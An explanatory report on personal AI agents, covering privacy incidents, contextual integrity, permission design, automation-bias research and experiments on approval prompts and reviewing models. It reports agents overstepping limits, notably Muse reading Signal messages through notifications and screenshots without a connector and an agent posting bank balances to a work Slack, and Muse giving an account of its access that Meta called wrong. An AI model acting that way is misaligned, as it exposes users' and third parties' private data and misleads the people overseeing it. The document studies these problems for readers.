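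Mac later wrote that the agent had "handled an ambiguous instruction badly" by confusing chat groups with similar names. He said the Grok Bot team told him it had fixed the problem. He did not explain how Personal CFO could post to Slack when he had linked Slack to the other agent. Giving the agents different names and jobs had not prevented it from doing so.

The read-only setting kept the agent from moving money but did not limit what it could disclose. Clearer wording from Mac, or clearer names for the groups, might have prevented this mix-up, but people often write ambiguous instructions. A stronger safeguard would attach a rule to the data, so that figures from the bank go only to Mac unless he approves another recipient. If the agent then confused two groups, the software would hold the message back.

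### Signal messages without a Signal connector

Muse, Meta's AI agent, reminded a Meta employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, which encrypts messages so that only the devices at either end can read them. The employee was using Muse on her own phone, and wrote in an internal post that she "definitely did not grant it access to other apps". A colleague replied that Muse had permission by default to read push notifications on Android phones, and that this had surprised him too. Reuters reported the exchange on 18 November 2026 in a story The Star published as *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*.

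An Android notification usually contains the text of the new message, so a program that can read notifications can read the message. IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests* points out that Signal's encryption stayed intact, because the phone had already decrypted the text to display it.

Reuters described the employee's post to staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's impact on society, and worked with them to reproduce what she had seen. The testers asked Muse to read Signal messages on different devices. According to the fuller version in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*, Muse bypassed its own connector system on two of them. On an Android phone it took the text from notifications. On an Apple laptop it combined screenshots with the accessibility tools that help people with disabilities operate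 a computer. An iPhone blocked the same requests. Because the testers asked for the messages, the only evidence of how often Muse uses these methods unasked is what employees posted.

Meta called the cases "isolated incidents" and said that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. Google likewise said that people must deliberately grant access to Android notifications. UA.News' *Meta employees reported possible access by Muse AI agent to Signal chats* reports that Meta also told Ars Technica that its employees use different versions of Muse from the public. This could explain some of the employees' reports, but it explains the tests less well, because the testers came from Signal and AI Now.

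The employee's belief that Muse couldn't read her Signal messages would be reasonable even if Meta and Google are right that she tapped a button at some point. Muse offers connectors for particular services, and she had not connected Signal. But notification access covers every app on the phone. Its name describes a technical means of access, and few people setting up an assistant would work out that it includes messages from their sister. The accessibility permission on a Mac is even harder to interpret, since most people would expect it to concern disability.

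Muse could have prevented the surprise by reading only the services listed as connected, or at least by naming Signal when it asked for notification access. *ИИ-агент Meta прочитал переписку в Signal, к которой не имел доступа*, on the Russian-language site GSMinfo, advises setting Signal to leave names and text out of its notifications, but the employee would have had to know first that Muse could read her messages through them.

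Signal's president, Meredith Whittaker, wants a standard way for developers to mark an app as off limits to agents, which AI companies would have to honour and operating systems would enforce. Signal started restricting AI assistants on Android and iPhone two days after the report, according to GSMinfo, but acknowledges that assistants can still reach the app by other routes, especially on Macs. Apple has tightened the accessibility permission in a test version of macOS and is adding permissions designed for agents. Permissions already granted stay in effect, though, so anyone who clicked through Muse's setup in September has to find the setting and switch it off themselves.

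### The columnist's messages

The companies and the users mostly agree on what happened in the four cases above, but not in the case of Jason Aten, a columnist for Inc. magazine who installed Muse on an iPhone and a Mac mini. He was discussing the new iPhones with his podcast co-host in Apple's Messages app when Muse suggested the conversation as a subject for a column and offered to research it. It also mentioned a message from his editor about a Monday deadline. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* quotes Aten as remembering that he had explicitly refused Muse access to his messages.

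Aten asked Muse how it knew. Muse said it had seen notifications, an explanation Meta has since called wrong. He then found a record on his Mac indicating that Muse had synced his messages database up to row 187,462, which would be hard to explain if it had seen only notifications. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's Muse AI agent accused of accessing sensitive user data* adds that he had not given Muse Full Disk Access, the macOS permission a program needs to open that database.

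Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, replied that message syncing is "entirely opt-in" and requires both Full Disk Access and a Messages connector that the user switches on inside Muse. David Singleton, a Meta executive, said that even a bug in Muse could not bypass these steps, according to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026), an outside developer, describes checking part of this. He added test code to his own Mac app to read the messages database, and macOS blocked the attempt. When he tried to control another program that already had Full Disk Access, macOS displayed a prompt that Aten would surely have noticed.

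Reece's test makes it unlikely that Muse opened the database without permission. Aten may have granted permission and forgotten, or clicked something he didn't understand. In either case, Muse should have appeared in the Mac's list of programs with Full Disk Access, but Aten says it did not, according to Centrum.cz's *Metin agent Muse tvrdil, že viděl jen notifikace*. The same article lists a misreading of the sync record and a real software fault among the explanations still open. Another possibility is that Muse read the messages from the screen, which the later Signal tests showed it could do on a Mac. That could explain where its information about the conversation came from, but not where it got the row number. Business Today's *Meta’s Muse AI raises privacy concerns after accessing Signal messages* states that Meta had described the incident as a bug, which contradicts what Stone and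 Singleton said in September.

Nobody outside Meta can settle this without examining the machine. In a reply to Singleton that Engadget quotes, Aten wrote that even if he did click something without realising, a system shouldn't surprise people in this way. If Meta's account is right, his case resembles Robb's, because both users technically gave a permission they believed they had refused.

### The setting in which people shared something

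So far this section has covered what the user allowed, but much of what an agent reads comes from other people or is about them. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy that suits this problem well. She argued that information carries the norms of the setting in which someone shared it, and that a flow of information breaches privacy when it violates those norms.

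Whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or because the law requires it. When a patient tells her doctor about an illness and the doctor tells a specialist, this fits the norms of medicine. If the doctor told the patient's employer instead, only the recipient and the terms would change, but almost everyone would call it a violation.

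On Nissenbaum's view, the fault was that Mac's bank balances, which pass between a bank and its customer in confidence, reached his employees. The agent gave a similar reason in its apology, calling the Slack team the "Wrong audience for personal cash". Two simpler views of privacy are less help here. One treats privacy as secrecy, so the balances lost their protection once Mac shared them with his agent. The other allows any use of information once its owner has consented, and Mac had consented to the agent's reading them.

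Agents strain these norms because they are most useful when they combine information from different settings. People have long kept mail, money and work apart without trying, because the information was in different places and moving it took effort. An agent removes that effort. Even a single mailbox can mix several settings. Engadget points out that anyone who has emailed a tax document or a medical record also gives the agent that document when they give it access to their mail.

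These questions arise even in planning a birthday party. According to Mint, Shalini Dinesh of Austin had Muse organise her son's thirteenth, and it looked for restaurants that could allow for the guests' allergies. Parents presumably tell a host about an allergy so that their child can eat safely. Telling the caterer that one portion must be free of nuts serves that purpose, but texting every family the child's name and allergy would not, even if Dinesh had allowed Muse to read the allergies and text all the parents.

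The sister who wrote on Signal had no say in whether Muse read her message. The same problem arises even when the user has clearly consented. In August 2026 OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Messages. *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the person installing it must approve three separate macOS permissions. Nobody asks the user's correspondents for permission or notifies them.

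Security specialists disagree about how serious this is. Paul Walsh compares the plugin to spyware. He says it differs from screenshotting a message and passing it on, which people can already do, because a screenshot is one person betraying a confidence, while the plugin lets a third party into the conversation. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thinks "spyware" is a little too strong, because the feature is off until the user turns it on, but he agrees that it carries significant risk.

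The disagreement depends partly on whether an agent counts as a new recipient or as a tool that the original recipient uses. Nobody thinks that a search box in a mail program violates the sender's privacy. OpenAI says that its plugin reads messages only when a request calls for them and that conversations stay on the Mac by default, which makes it much like a search box. If the user stores the conversation in the cloud, its content may also feed ChatGPT's memory, which weakens the comparison. An agent that reads continuously, remembers what it reads on a company's servers and brings it up later in another context is hard to see as anything but a new recipient.

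Nissenbaum's theory is limited here because it starts from existing norms, and nobody has had time to form norms about agents. Nissenbaum does allow new flows if they serve the purposes of a setting better than the old ones did, but people will disagree about when they do. The theory also can't require consent from everyone involved, because then no agent could open a mailbox. A workable rule might let an agent use a person's message to help answer that person, but require a better reason for carrying its contents anywhere else. Software would still have to recognise which setting a message belongs to, and Mac's agent couldn't tell two chat groups apart.

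### Narrow permissions and what they cost

The usual remedy is narrower permissions. According to Axios, Meta says users can limit Muse's permissions to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. The table applies limits like these to the four cases, along with one that Meta doesn't list.

| Limit | Example | Would it have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Answer questions about the keyboard but accept no offers | Robb, yes, if "answer questions" excludes giving the address |
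| Service | The bank and private chats, no Slack | Mac, yes, if software enforces it. The Signal user had connected no such service in the first place |
| Amount | Nothing above $20 without approval | Benning, yes, if store credit counts as money |
| Time | Permission ends on Sunday night | Hardly. Robb's address went out within a day, and Mac and Benning wanted lasting help |
| Recipient | Bank figures go only to their owner | Mac, yes. Robb too, if only buyers he had accepted could receive the address |

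The recipient limit does well because the harm in two of the cases came from disclosure. It also helps when nobody has made a mistake, because any email or web page an agent reads may contain hostile instructions, and an agent that can send private data only to its owner is less useful to an attacker. An amount limit is the easiest to understand and catches simple errors. According to UA.News, one tester at Meta said that Muse had signed his dog up for insurance at $888 a month instead of $200.

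Time limits are weakest for reading, because an agent keeps what it has read after its permission expires, even though it can no longer spend once a permission to spend runs out. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto told the Associated Press that an agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history within seconds, and that there is "no taking back" what it has seen. Users can stop Dots sharing memory with ChatGPT, but that doesn't automatically delete what the two have already shared.

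Somebody has to understand every setting that limits what an agent can do. Jesse Levey, a startup founder, tried to have Muse manage his three children's activities and guessed that it would need access to "maybe like 65 different apps", he told the Wall Street Journal in the story that Mint carries. If he set read and write access separately for each app, he would have to make 130 decisions. Deciding which apps could pass information to which others would require another 4,160 (65 × 64).

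Nobody will do that, and people who face settings they don't understand may well choose the broadest one to get the thing working. This already happens on Macs. macOS can give a program access to particular folders, but The Eclectic Light Company, a site for Mac specialists, reports that users widely misunderstand this protection and grant Full Disk Access unnecessarily. Finer choices can therefore lead people to grant broader permissions than cruder ones would. Sometimes the platform offers no narrow choice. The ChatGPT plugin, for example, needs Full Disk Access to search a single app.

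Grouping apps is a more promising way to cut the number. If a user sorts her apps into family, money and work, only six kinds of flow cross a boundary. The agent could move information freely within each group and ask before taking it from one to another. She would lose some convenience, because a mortgage adviser needs to see bank figures. She would also see more prompts, and Meta's executives already worry that frequent prompts lead people to approve by reflex. But six rules are few enough to read, which matters because Meta's terms hold users responsible for what the agent does. Mac had tried something similar with his two agents, but it failed because software didn't enforce the boundary he had in mind. A maker that offers groups would therefore have to enforce them outside the model.

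Levey gave up on Muse for the children's schedules and asked Claude whether a more powerful agent could handle them while addressing his privacy concerns. Claude suggested a part-time human household manager. It added that an AI version was possible, but "the build will take months of your attention".

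## Why people are poor monitors of reliable automation

Permissions limit the damage an agent can do, but someone still has to notice the mistakes it makes within them. That is usually the user, who often notices late. Robb learned about the keyboard sale at night, long after a stranger had given up waiting at his door.

Engineers call the user's job supervisory control. According to *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, a reference article that draws on the engineer Thomas Sheridan, a supervisor directs automated systems much as a manager directs staff. She gives instructions, the automation turns them into detailed actions, and she gets a summary back. Her work has five steps: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. In the school-trip example, the parent would decide what to hand over, tell the agent how she likes things done, watch what it does, step in when something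 goes wrong and change her instructions afterwards. Personal agents make the first two steps easy. Psychologists have studied monitoring since the 1940s and found that people are bad at it in fairly specific ways.

### What the software takes over

How much a supervisor has to watch depends on what the software does for her. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do and carrying out the choice. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. The paper describes ten levels of automation for decisions. At level 1 the person does everything herself. At level 5 the computer carries out its own suggestion if she approves, at level 6 it gives her a limited time to object before acting, and at level 10 it acts without regard to her.

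| Stage | What the school-trip agent does | Degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Finds the school's email and looks up the day in the calendar | High, since the parent asked for neither |
| Analysing it | Picks out the line about chaperones and concludes that she is free | High |
| Choosing what to do | Fills in the slip on its own initiative, but asks about chaperoning | High for the slip, about level 5 for chaperoning |
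| Carrying it out | Completes the form, and sends the confirmation after she says yes | High once she has approved |

The agent asks the parent before it commits her to anything, so she appears to be in charge. But her answer depends on what information the agent found and how it interpreted that information. If her work shifts are in a calendar that the agent can't read, she may agree to a trip she can't go on.

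### The ironies of automation

The best-known explanation of why supervision fails is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is about industrial plants and aircraft. She starts with designers who think the human operator is unreliable and try to replace him. They automate whatever they know how to automate and leave him the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. An agent's user gets a similar mixture. She may have to type in a login code, choose between two appointments that clash and sort out a booking she never wanted.

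The operator also has to watch for faults, which are rare if the automation is reliable. Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. An alarm therefore has to detect the faults, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

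Even if the operator stays alert, he is checking a computer that the company installed because it does the job better than he does. It may weigh more factors than he can, and faster, so he can't follow its decisions as it makes them. He can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

A person monitoring an automated plant has to take over when something goes wrong. This requires practised skill, knowledge of how the plant behaves and a picture of its present state, all of which come from running it. Operators who controlled a plant by hand sometimes came in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who only watches has no such picture and little practice, yet has to take over just when the plant is behaving oddly and controlling it takes more skill than usual. The first people to monitor a new system can still rely on what they learned from manual control,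 but their successors can't. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automation may require the greatest investment in training, because its operators so rarely get to practise.

The point about taking over matters most when there is little time. She recommends that a process stop automatically if it can do so safely and cheaply. Much office work can be stopped this way. A client letter, for example, can usually wait while the user works out what has happened.

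Another of her warnings applies better to agents. Automatic control can compensate for a growing fault, so the readings look normal until the fault is beyond control. She therefore thought automatic systems "should fail obviously". Language models often don't, because a letter with a wrong figure can be as fluent and complete as a correct one.

### Four ways to miss the same mistake

Suppose the agent signs the parent up to chaperone on Thursday, but the school has since moved the trip to Friday in a second email. She doesn't notice the mistake. Researchers have four terms that might apply.

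Vigilance decrement is the tendency of people to get worse at detecting rare events the longer they watch for them. Perhaps the parent sat down to read everything the agent had done that month and missed the wrong day because she reached it after fifty minutes, when she would have spotted it in the first ten.

Endsley describes three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. The parent may never have seen the second email. She may have seen it without realising that it affected the sign-up. Or she may have realised that but not foreseen that she would be on a coach during Friday's meeting at work.

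Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability warrants. In this version, the parent never opened the agent's record because the agent had been right thirty times before.

Automation bias means relying on a system's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Here the parent noticed that the email and the calendar entry disagreed, and went with the calendar because the agent had filled it in.

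A break would help with the first problem, and a clear notice that the school had changed the date would help with the second. Neither would help much if a parent doesn't look, or looks and then defers to the agent. Complacency and automation bias overlap, since someone who trusts an agent to flag problems may stop looking for them.

### The classic experiments

Norman Mackworth did the first well-known experiment on vigilance in the 1940s, after radar operators on wartime patrols began missing signals late in their watch. His participants watched a pointer move around a blank dial, one step a second, for two hours. Twelve times in each half hour, or about once in 150 steps, the pointer jumped two steps and they had to respond. They missed about 15 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and roughly a quarter in each later one. Because most of the decline came early, half an hour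 became the usual figure for how long people can monitor before their performance drops.

Later work limited what this shows. According to *Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, Raja Parasuraman showed in 1979 that people get worse at perceiving signals only when the task loads their memory and events come quickly. In slower tasks, they may perceive signals as well as before but become more reluctant to respond.

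Mackworth's dial had no automation, but Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) included it in the monitoring task they studied in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer, in two experiments with four 30-minute sessions. In the main experiment, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

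After about 20 minutes, people with constant automation were much worse at noticing its failures. They caught about a third of them on average, compared with about four fifths in the group whose automation varied. But people whose only task was to watch for malfunctions were very good at it, whether or not the automation varied. The difficulty seems to come from having other work to do at the same time. That is a problem for personal agents, because people use them to free themselves for other things.

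The constant group included people whose automation was consistently poor. They had plenty of reasons to keep monitoring it, so its consistency, rather than its quality, presumably made them less watchful.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied how people take over when automation fails. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system that later failed, under one of five arrangements. As MITRE describes them, from least to most automated, the person worked alone, received suggestions, agreed to the system's decision, could only veto it, or did nothing. After the failure, people who had worked with full automation took longer to decide. They had perceived the facts about as well as the others but understood them less well, a loss at the second of Endsley's levels of situation awareness. These effects were smaller under the intermediate arrangements. Endsley and Kiris thought the main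 cause was the shift from working out decisions to passively receiving them.

The standard experiment on automation bias is by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999). They gave 80 students a simulated flight task with gauges that were always correct, and gave half of them a computer aid that was usually correct. When the aid failed to mention an event, the students who had it missed about four in ten of these events, while the students without it missed hardly any. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it more often than not, even though the gauges contradicted it.

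A meta-analysis of 18 experiments by Linda Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found that more automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload, but left people less aware of the situation and worse at coping when the automation failed. These problems were most likely once automation moved from analysing information to choosing actions. An AI agent makes the same move when it goes from summarising emails to answering them.

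### Reviewing work after it is done

Most of these people were watching a running system and had to react quickly. An agent's user more often reads about the agent's actions hours after it took them. Opinions differ on how much of the older research applies to such users. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of a 2025 seminar, includes a talk in which Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg argue that many supposedly new problems in overseeing AI are "not so new at all". But the seminar defined oversight as monitoring and intervening, typically while the system is running.

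Vigilance decrement probably applies least here, because the parent doesn't have to watch continuously and can stop and come back after dinner. It could still affect someone who has to review sixty drafts in one sitting. Situation awareness also works differently, because she can rebuild it by reading the emails, but that takes time and she won't do it unless she suspects a problem.

According to Langer and colleagues, an overseer needs access to the relevant facts, the power to change the outcome, self-control and suitable intentions. Reviewing an interface's actions afterwards gives the user better access to the facts, since nothing moves while she reads, but she may no longer be able to change the outcome if, for example, the interface has already sent a letter.

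Complacency and automation bias should carry over well to office work, because neither depends on timing. They might even be worse there. The students in Skitka's experiment could have seen the truth by glancing at gauges that were always right. Someone checking a letter has no such gauge, and has to think of what might be wrong and then find something to compare the letter with.

### A test with finished work

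*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied this kind of review. Pattie Maes, who argued for delegation in the 1997 debate, is a co-author.

In initial half-hour interviews, 12 regular users of generative AI, including students and working professionals, said they checked its work more when the stakes were high and less when they were in a hurry or the AI had been doing well. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another watched YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background. Some stopped checking on purpose. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped, as when an AI cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped" the person back to attention. Several had kept prompting an agent without thinking about what it produced, just telling it that something didn't work and to fix it.

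Based on the interviews, the main experiment used programming tasks, because a researcher can establish whether code is correct. The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35, and most rated their Python programming skills as intermediate. Each did six short tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, silently flawed on another and visibly flawed on the third, in varying order.

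Participants could move on only after the code passed an automatic check. Correct code and silently flawed code both passed, while visibly flawed code failed with a comment that explained the problem. The instructions warned participants that the check covered only basic functions. They could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent, and they finished a task when they were satisfied.

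In one task, the agent had to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, but it silently ignored the refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. But anyone who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the total wasn't zero.

Participants found and fixed 28 of the 71 silent flaws for which there were usable results, or 39 percent. Nearly all of them had tried to check. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

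| How far the participant got | Out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond the required automatic check | 65 |
| Tested a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced a result that exposed the flaw | 35 |
| Recognised the flaw | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Two more participants fixed the flaw by other routes. The largest drop was between the first and second rows, where people reran an existing example or asked the agent to "check" its work without saying what to look for. People who tested a particular risk had a 26 in 40 chance of success. Five people had the evidence in front of them but didn't see what it meant, which is closer to poor understanding than to poor effort.

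Participants' confidence gave almost no warning of the flaws they missed. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants failed to fix a silent flaw, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The 16 people who caught one silent flaw and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught.

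Beginners fixed 17 percent of the silent flaws, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Practice in delegating is no substitute for knowing the subject, since experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

The participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded heart and breathing measures. The results are discouraging for products that would detect inattention this way. People who fixed a silent flaw seemed to move their eyes less, but the pattern mostly disappeared or reversed when the researchers compared each person's successes with their own failures. The watch data did not distinguish success from failure, and the pulse signal from the glasses was too noisy to use.

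Simpler measures better distinguished success from failure. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent flaw and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. They were also not typing for 62 percent of the time when they succeeded, compared with 43 percent when they failed, presumably because they were reading or thinking. A product that measured attention by clicks and keystrokes could easily mistake the best reviewers for idle ones.

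Visible failures caused far less trouble, but this is weak evidence of good oversight because nobody could continue until the check passed. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent flaws that came directly after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The paper suggests that a failure makes people more careful and that a single success undoes the effect. I doubt this is the whole explanation. If the extra care had merely worn off, people should have returned to the 39 percent they fixed when the silent flaw came before the visible one, rather than dropping to 9 percent. Only six people had a correct task in between, so chance could account for much of the difference.

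More data support the improvement between rounds. Participants fixed 28 percent of silent flaws in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after seeing their results. They were no more likely to do extra checks, but they recognised flaws much more often. Seeing what they had missed may have taught them where to look. It may also have alerted them that the experiment contained traps, as one participant said it did, and people rarely get that hint in real work.

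### Laboratory tasks and trained operators

The overall figure of 39 percent depends heavily on which six flaws the researchers planted. Only one of 12 participants fixed the flaw in a timetable task, where the agent merged classes that ran back to back, while nine of 12 fixed the one about refunds. The tasks were also short and had no consequences, and one participant said she would have checked more if they had mattered. I think the sequence in the table is likely to generalise better than its numbers, because a useful check needs the same steps whatever the task.

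Critics have long raised similar objections to the older experiments, which often used students and simplified simulations. Research in realistic control rooms sometimes differs from what laboratory models predict, perhaps because trained crews share the work and know the plant well. But training doesn't remove the problem, since Mosier's group found both kinds of automation bias in professional pilots. Skitka's group found that two-person crews did no better than people working alone. A parent who installs Muse has no training in supervising it, so experiments with students may apply better to her than studies of nuclear operators.

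A broader objection is that such experiments count only what people miss. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that human-factors engineering treats variation in how people work as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would rarely succeed without it. A parent might ring the school on a hunch and discover the change of date, and no experiment with planted errors would count that. But she is unlikely to have such a hunch about a sign-up she never looked at.

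### Sensible economy or too little checking

Perhaps people check less because checking isn't worth the effort. Anyone who verified everything an agent did would lose the benefit of having one. On this view, much so-called complacency is a sensible use of limited attention, even though it means people miss some errors.

Whether that is true in a given case is partly a matter of arithmetic. Let *e* be the probability that a piece of work contains a mistake, *d* the probability that a check finds it, *L* the loss the check would then prevent and *k* the cost of checking. A check is worthwhile if

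*e* × *d* × *L* > *k*.

Suppose an agent writes letters to clients and sends them after the user has had a chance to read them. Reading a letter takes three minutes and catches 70% of serious mistakes, and each mistake that gets through takes 20 hours to fix. If one letter in 100 contains a serious mistake, reading a letter saves an average of 0.01 × 0.7 × 20 = 0.14 hours, or just over eight minutes. That is more than the three minutes it takes, so the user should read every letter. If only one letter in 500 contains such a mistake, reading saves less than two minutes, and she should let the letters go out unread. A letter with a serious mistake will eventually be sent, even though her decision not to check was sound.

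Proving complacency therefore requires showing that a person checked less than she should have, by a standard set independently of the result. A missed mistake is not enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* develops such a standard for a flight simulation with an automated task. It assigns penalties to different ways of dividing attention and calculates the best pattern of looking, which was the same however reliable the automation was. In earlier data, people using constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than this standard, but they became more efficient over time, which is the opposite of what growing complacency would produce. In the letter example, by contrast, the best amount of checking depends heavily on reliability, so a verdict of complacency depends on the penalties chosen for the model.

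The user also has to estimate *e*, which people can get wrong even when their reasoning seems sound to them. If she has read *n* letters carefully and found no mistakes, a common statistical rule lets her be 95 percent confident that fewer than 3/*n* of such letters contain a mistake she would find. Reading stops being worthwhile when that share, *e* × *d*, falls below *k*/*L*. For the client letters, *k*/*L* is 0.05/20, or 0.0025, so she would need to read about 1,200 letters without finding a mistake before she could safely stop. For routine messages, where a mistake would lose her half an hour, *k*/*L* is 0.1, and she would need to read only 30.

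A less strict standard would lower both numbers, but the first would still be 40 times the second. A run of thirty successes can thus justify ignoring the agent's routine messages, but it provides little evidence about its letters. Somebody who decides after a month that the agent "is doing a good job" may be badly wrong about the letters. The rule also assumes that the agent stays the same, but the maker may replace its model at any time.

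Sensible samplers should behave differently from complacent ones in ways that researchers can observe. A sensible sampler checks more when more is at stake, as the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they did. She also knows what she has skipped, so if she only glances at some code because the task is trivial, she should not be sure that it meets every requirement. Yet most participants who failed to fix a silent flaw were sure that the code met every requirement. In the first round, they had little reason to expect such a flaw. By the second, 26 of the 36 had let one through and participants had seen their results, but their average confidence on such tasks fell only from 4.17 to 4.09.

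The generic checks are also hard to justify as a way to save time. Asking an agent to check its own code is quick, but if the user has no particular fault in mind and accepts whatever the agent answers, *d* may be close to zero. Such a check is rarely worth even the little time it takes, and it does harm if it makes her feel she has been careful. She would do better to skip it and use the time to test one requirement that matters.

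An ordinary user could find out which kind of sampler she is. Planting errors for her to catch would measure *d* directly, but Bainbridge warned that operators stop trusting a system when its failure rate is artificially raised. A safer method would be to pick twenty of last month's letters at random and compare each with its source file. If three contain serious mistakes that she let through, she has been reading too few letters or reading them badly. She could tell which of these was the problem from a record of the letters she had opened.

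## What an approval prompt can and cannot secure

An approval prompt lets a user check an action before it happens, whereas rereading last month's letters finds mistakes only after clients have received them. The agent proposes one action, such as sending a letter, and waits until the user accepts or refuses it. Software can ask for approval reliably. When OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT agent asked before actions that called for confirmation, it did so 91 percent of the time, and OpenAI thinks the true rate is higher. In the test, it asked before every financial transaction and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes messages. The test didn't measure how users responded.

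An approval is only a button press that the software can record. Consent also requires a person to know what she is agreeing to. Robb, for example, approved a setting without knowing that it covered his address. Understanding is separate from both, since a user can approve a request without understanding it, or understand it and refuse. A user who approves a plan agrees to a list of steps before the agent has worked out the details. When a parent approves "return the slip and offer to chaperone," for instance, the confirmation email doesn't exist yet.

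For a "yes" to count as oversight, four things must hold:

- The user reads the request.
- She understands what the action would do.
- She could refuse, and refusing would stop the action.
- She would refuse if the action were wrong.

To check the last condition, researchers have to supply a bad proposal and see whether users approve it. Watching normal work isn't enough, because most proposals are fine and careful users approve those as readily as careless users do.

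### A dangerous command among harmless ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a large-scale experiment. Claude Code is the company's agent for programmers. It works partly through shell commands, lines of text that can do almost anything on a computer, including wiping its disk. Until August 2026, it normally asked the user before running them.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

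Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, blocked the command. Early in a session about 17 percent did, and after 50 or more earlier prompts about 5 percent. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its reviewing model, a second AI system that allows or blocks an agent's actions. It blocked 937 of them, or 89 percent, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. Anthropic reports the totals and the cases in which only one side blocked the command, and subtraction gives the rest:

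| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The column of commands that the model allowed shows how often people caught what the software missed. They stopped 6 of those 116 commands, or about 5 percent. If they had been as likely to stop these commands as any others, they would have stopped about 16, so the commands that the model missed were apparently harder for people too. Having a tester review every command that the model allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 percent.

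The 13.6 percent figure may not hold for people in general. The testers had no files of their own at risk, and a programmer looking at her company's database might read more carefully. Each tester also met only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that one tester in seven reads everything, or that every tester reads one prompt in seven. An employer could address the first problem by choosing careful reviewers, but the second would require different prompts. With only one dangerous command per tester, the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people and doesn't follow anyone as they tire. Testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more of the fast clickers.

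Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either the testers or the model in this experiment. A reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that made the reviewing model the default, so it had a strong motive to find that people do badly. Still, the testers would have had to block more than six times as many commands to match the model, and these flaws seem unlikely to explain the whole difference. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if they review those changes with far more care than the testers gave to a prompt.

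### An easier test

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) found that people did much better. The experiment was independent of any company. In it, 113 adults in the United States who didn't work in software each supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, with emails in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and tidying up in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven went beyond those goals, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

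The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of this overreach. They also approved 94 percent of the required actions, so they were telling the two apart, not just refusing often.

Several differences could explain why they did four times as well as Anthropic's testers. They read only 18 requests, written as plain descriptions of everyday actions instead of shell commands. More than a third of the requests overreached, which gives people a reason to keep reading. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones, and research on vigilance suggests that people easily miss rare events. Real work is closer to Anthropic's experiment in this respect.

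Some of the approvals in Yan's experiment were also reasonable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which wasn't part of the task but many travellers would welcome. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling.

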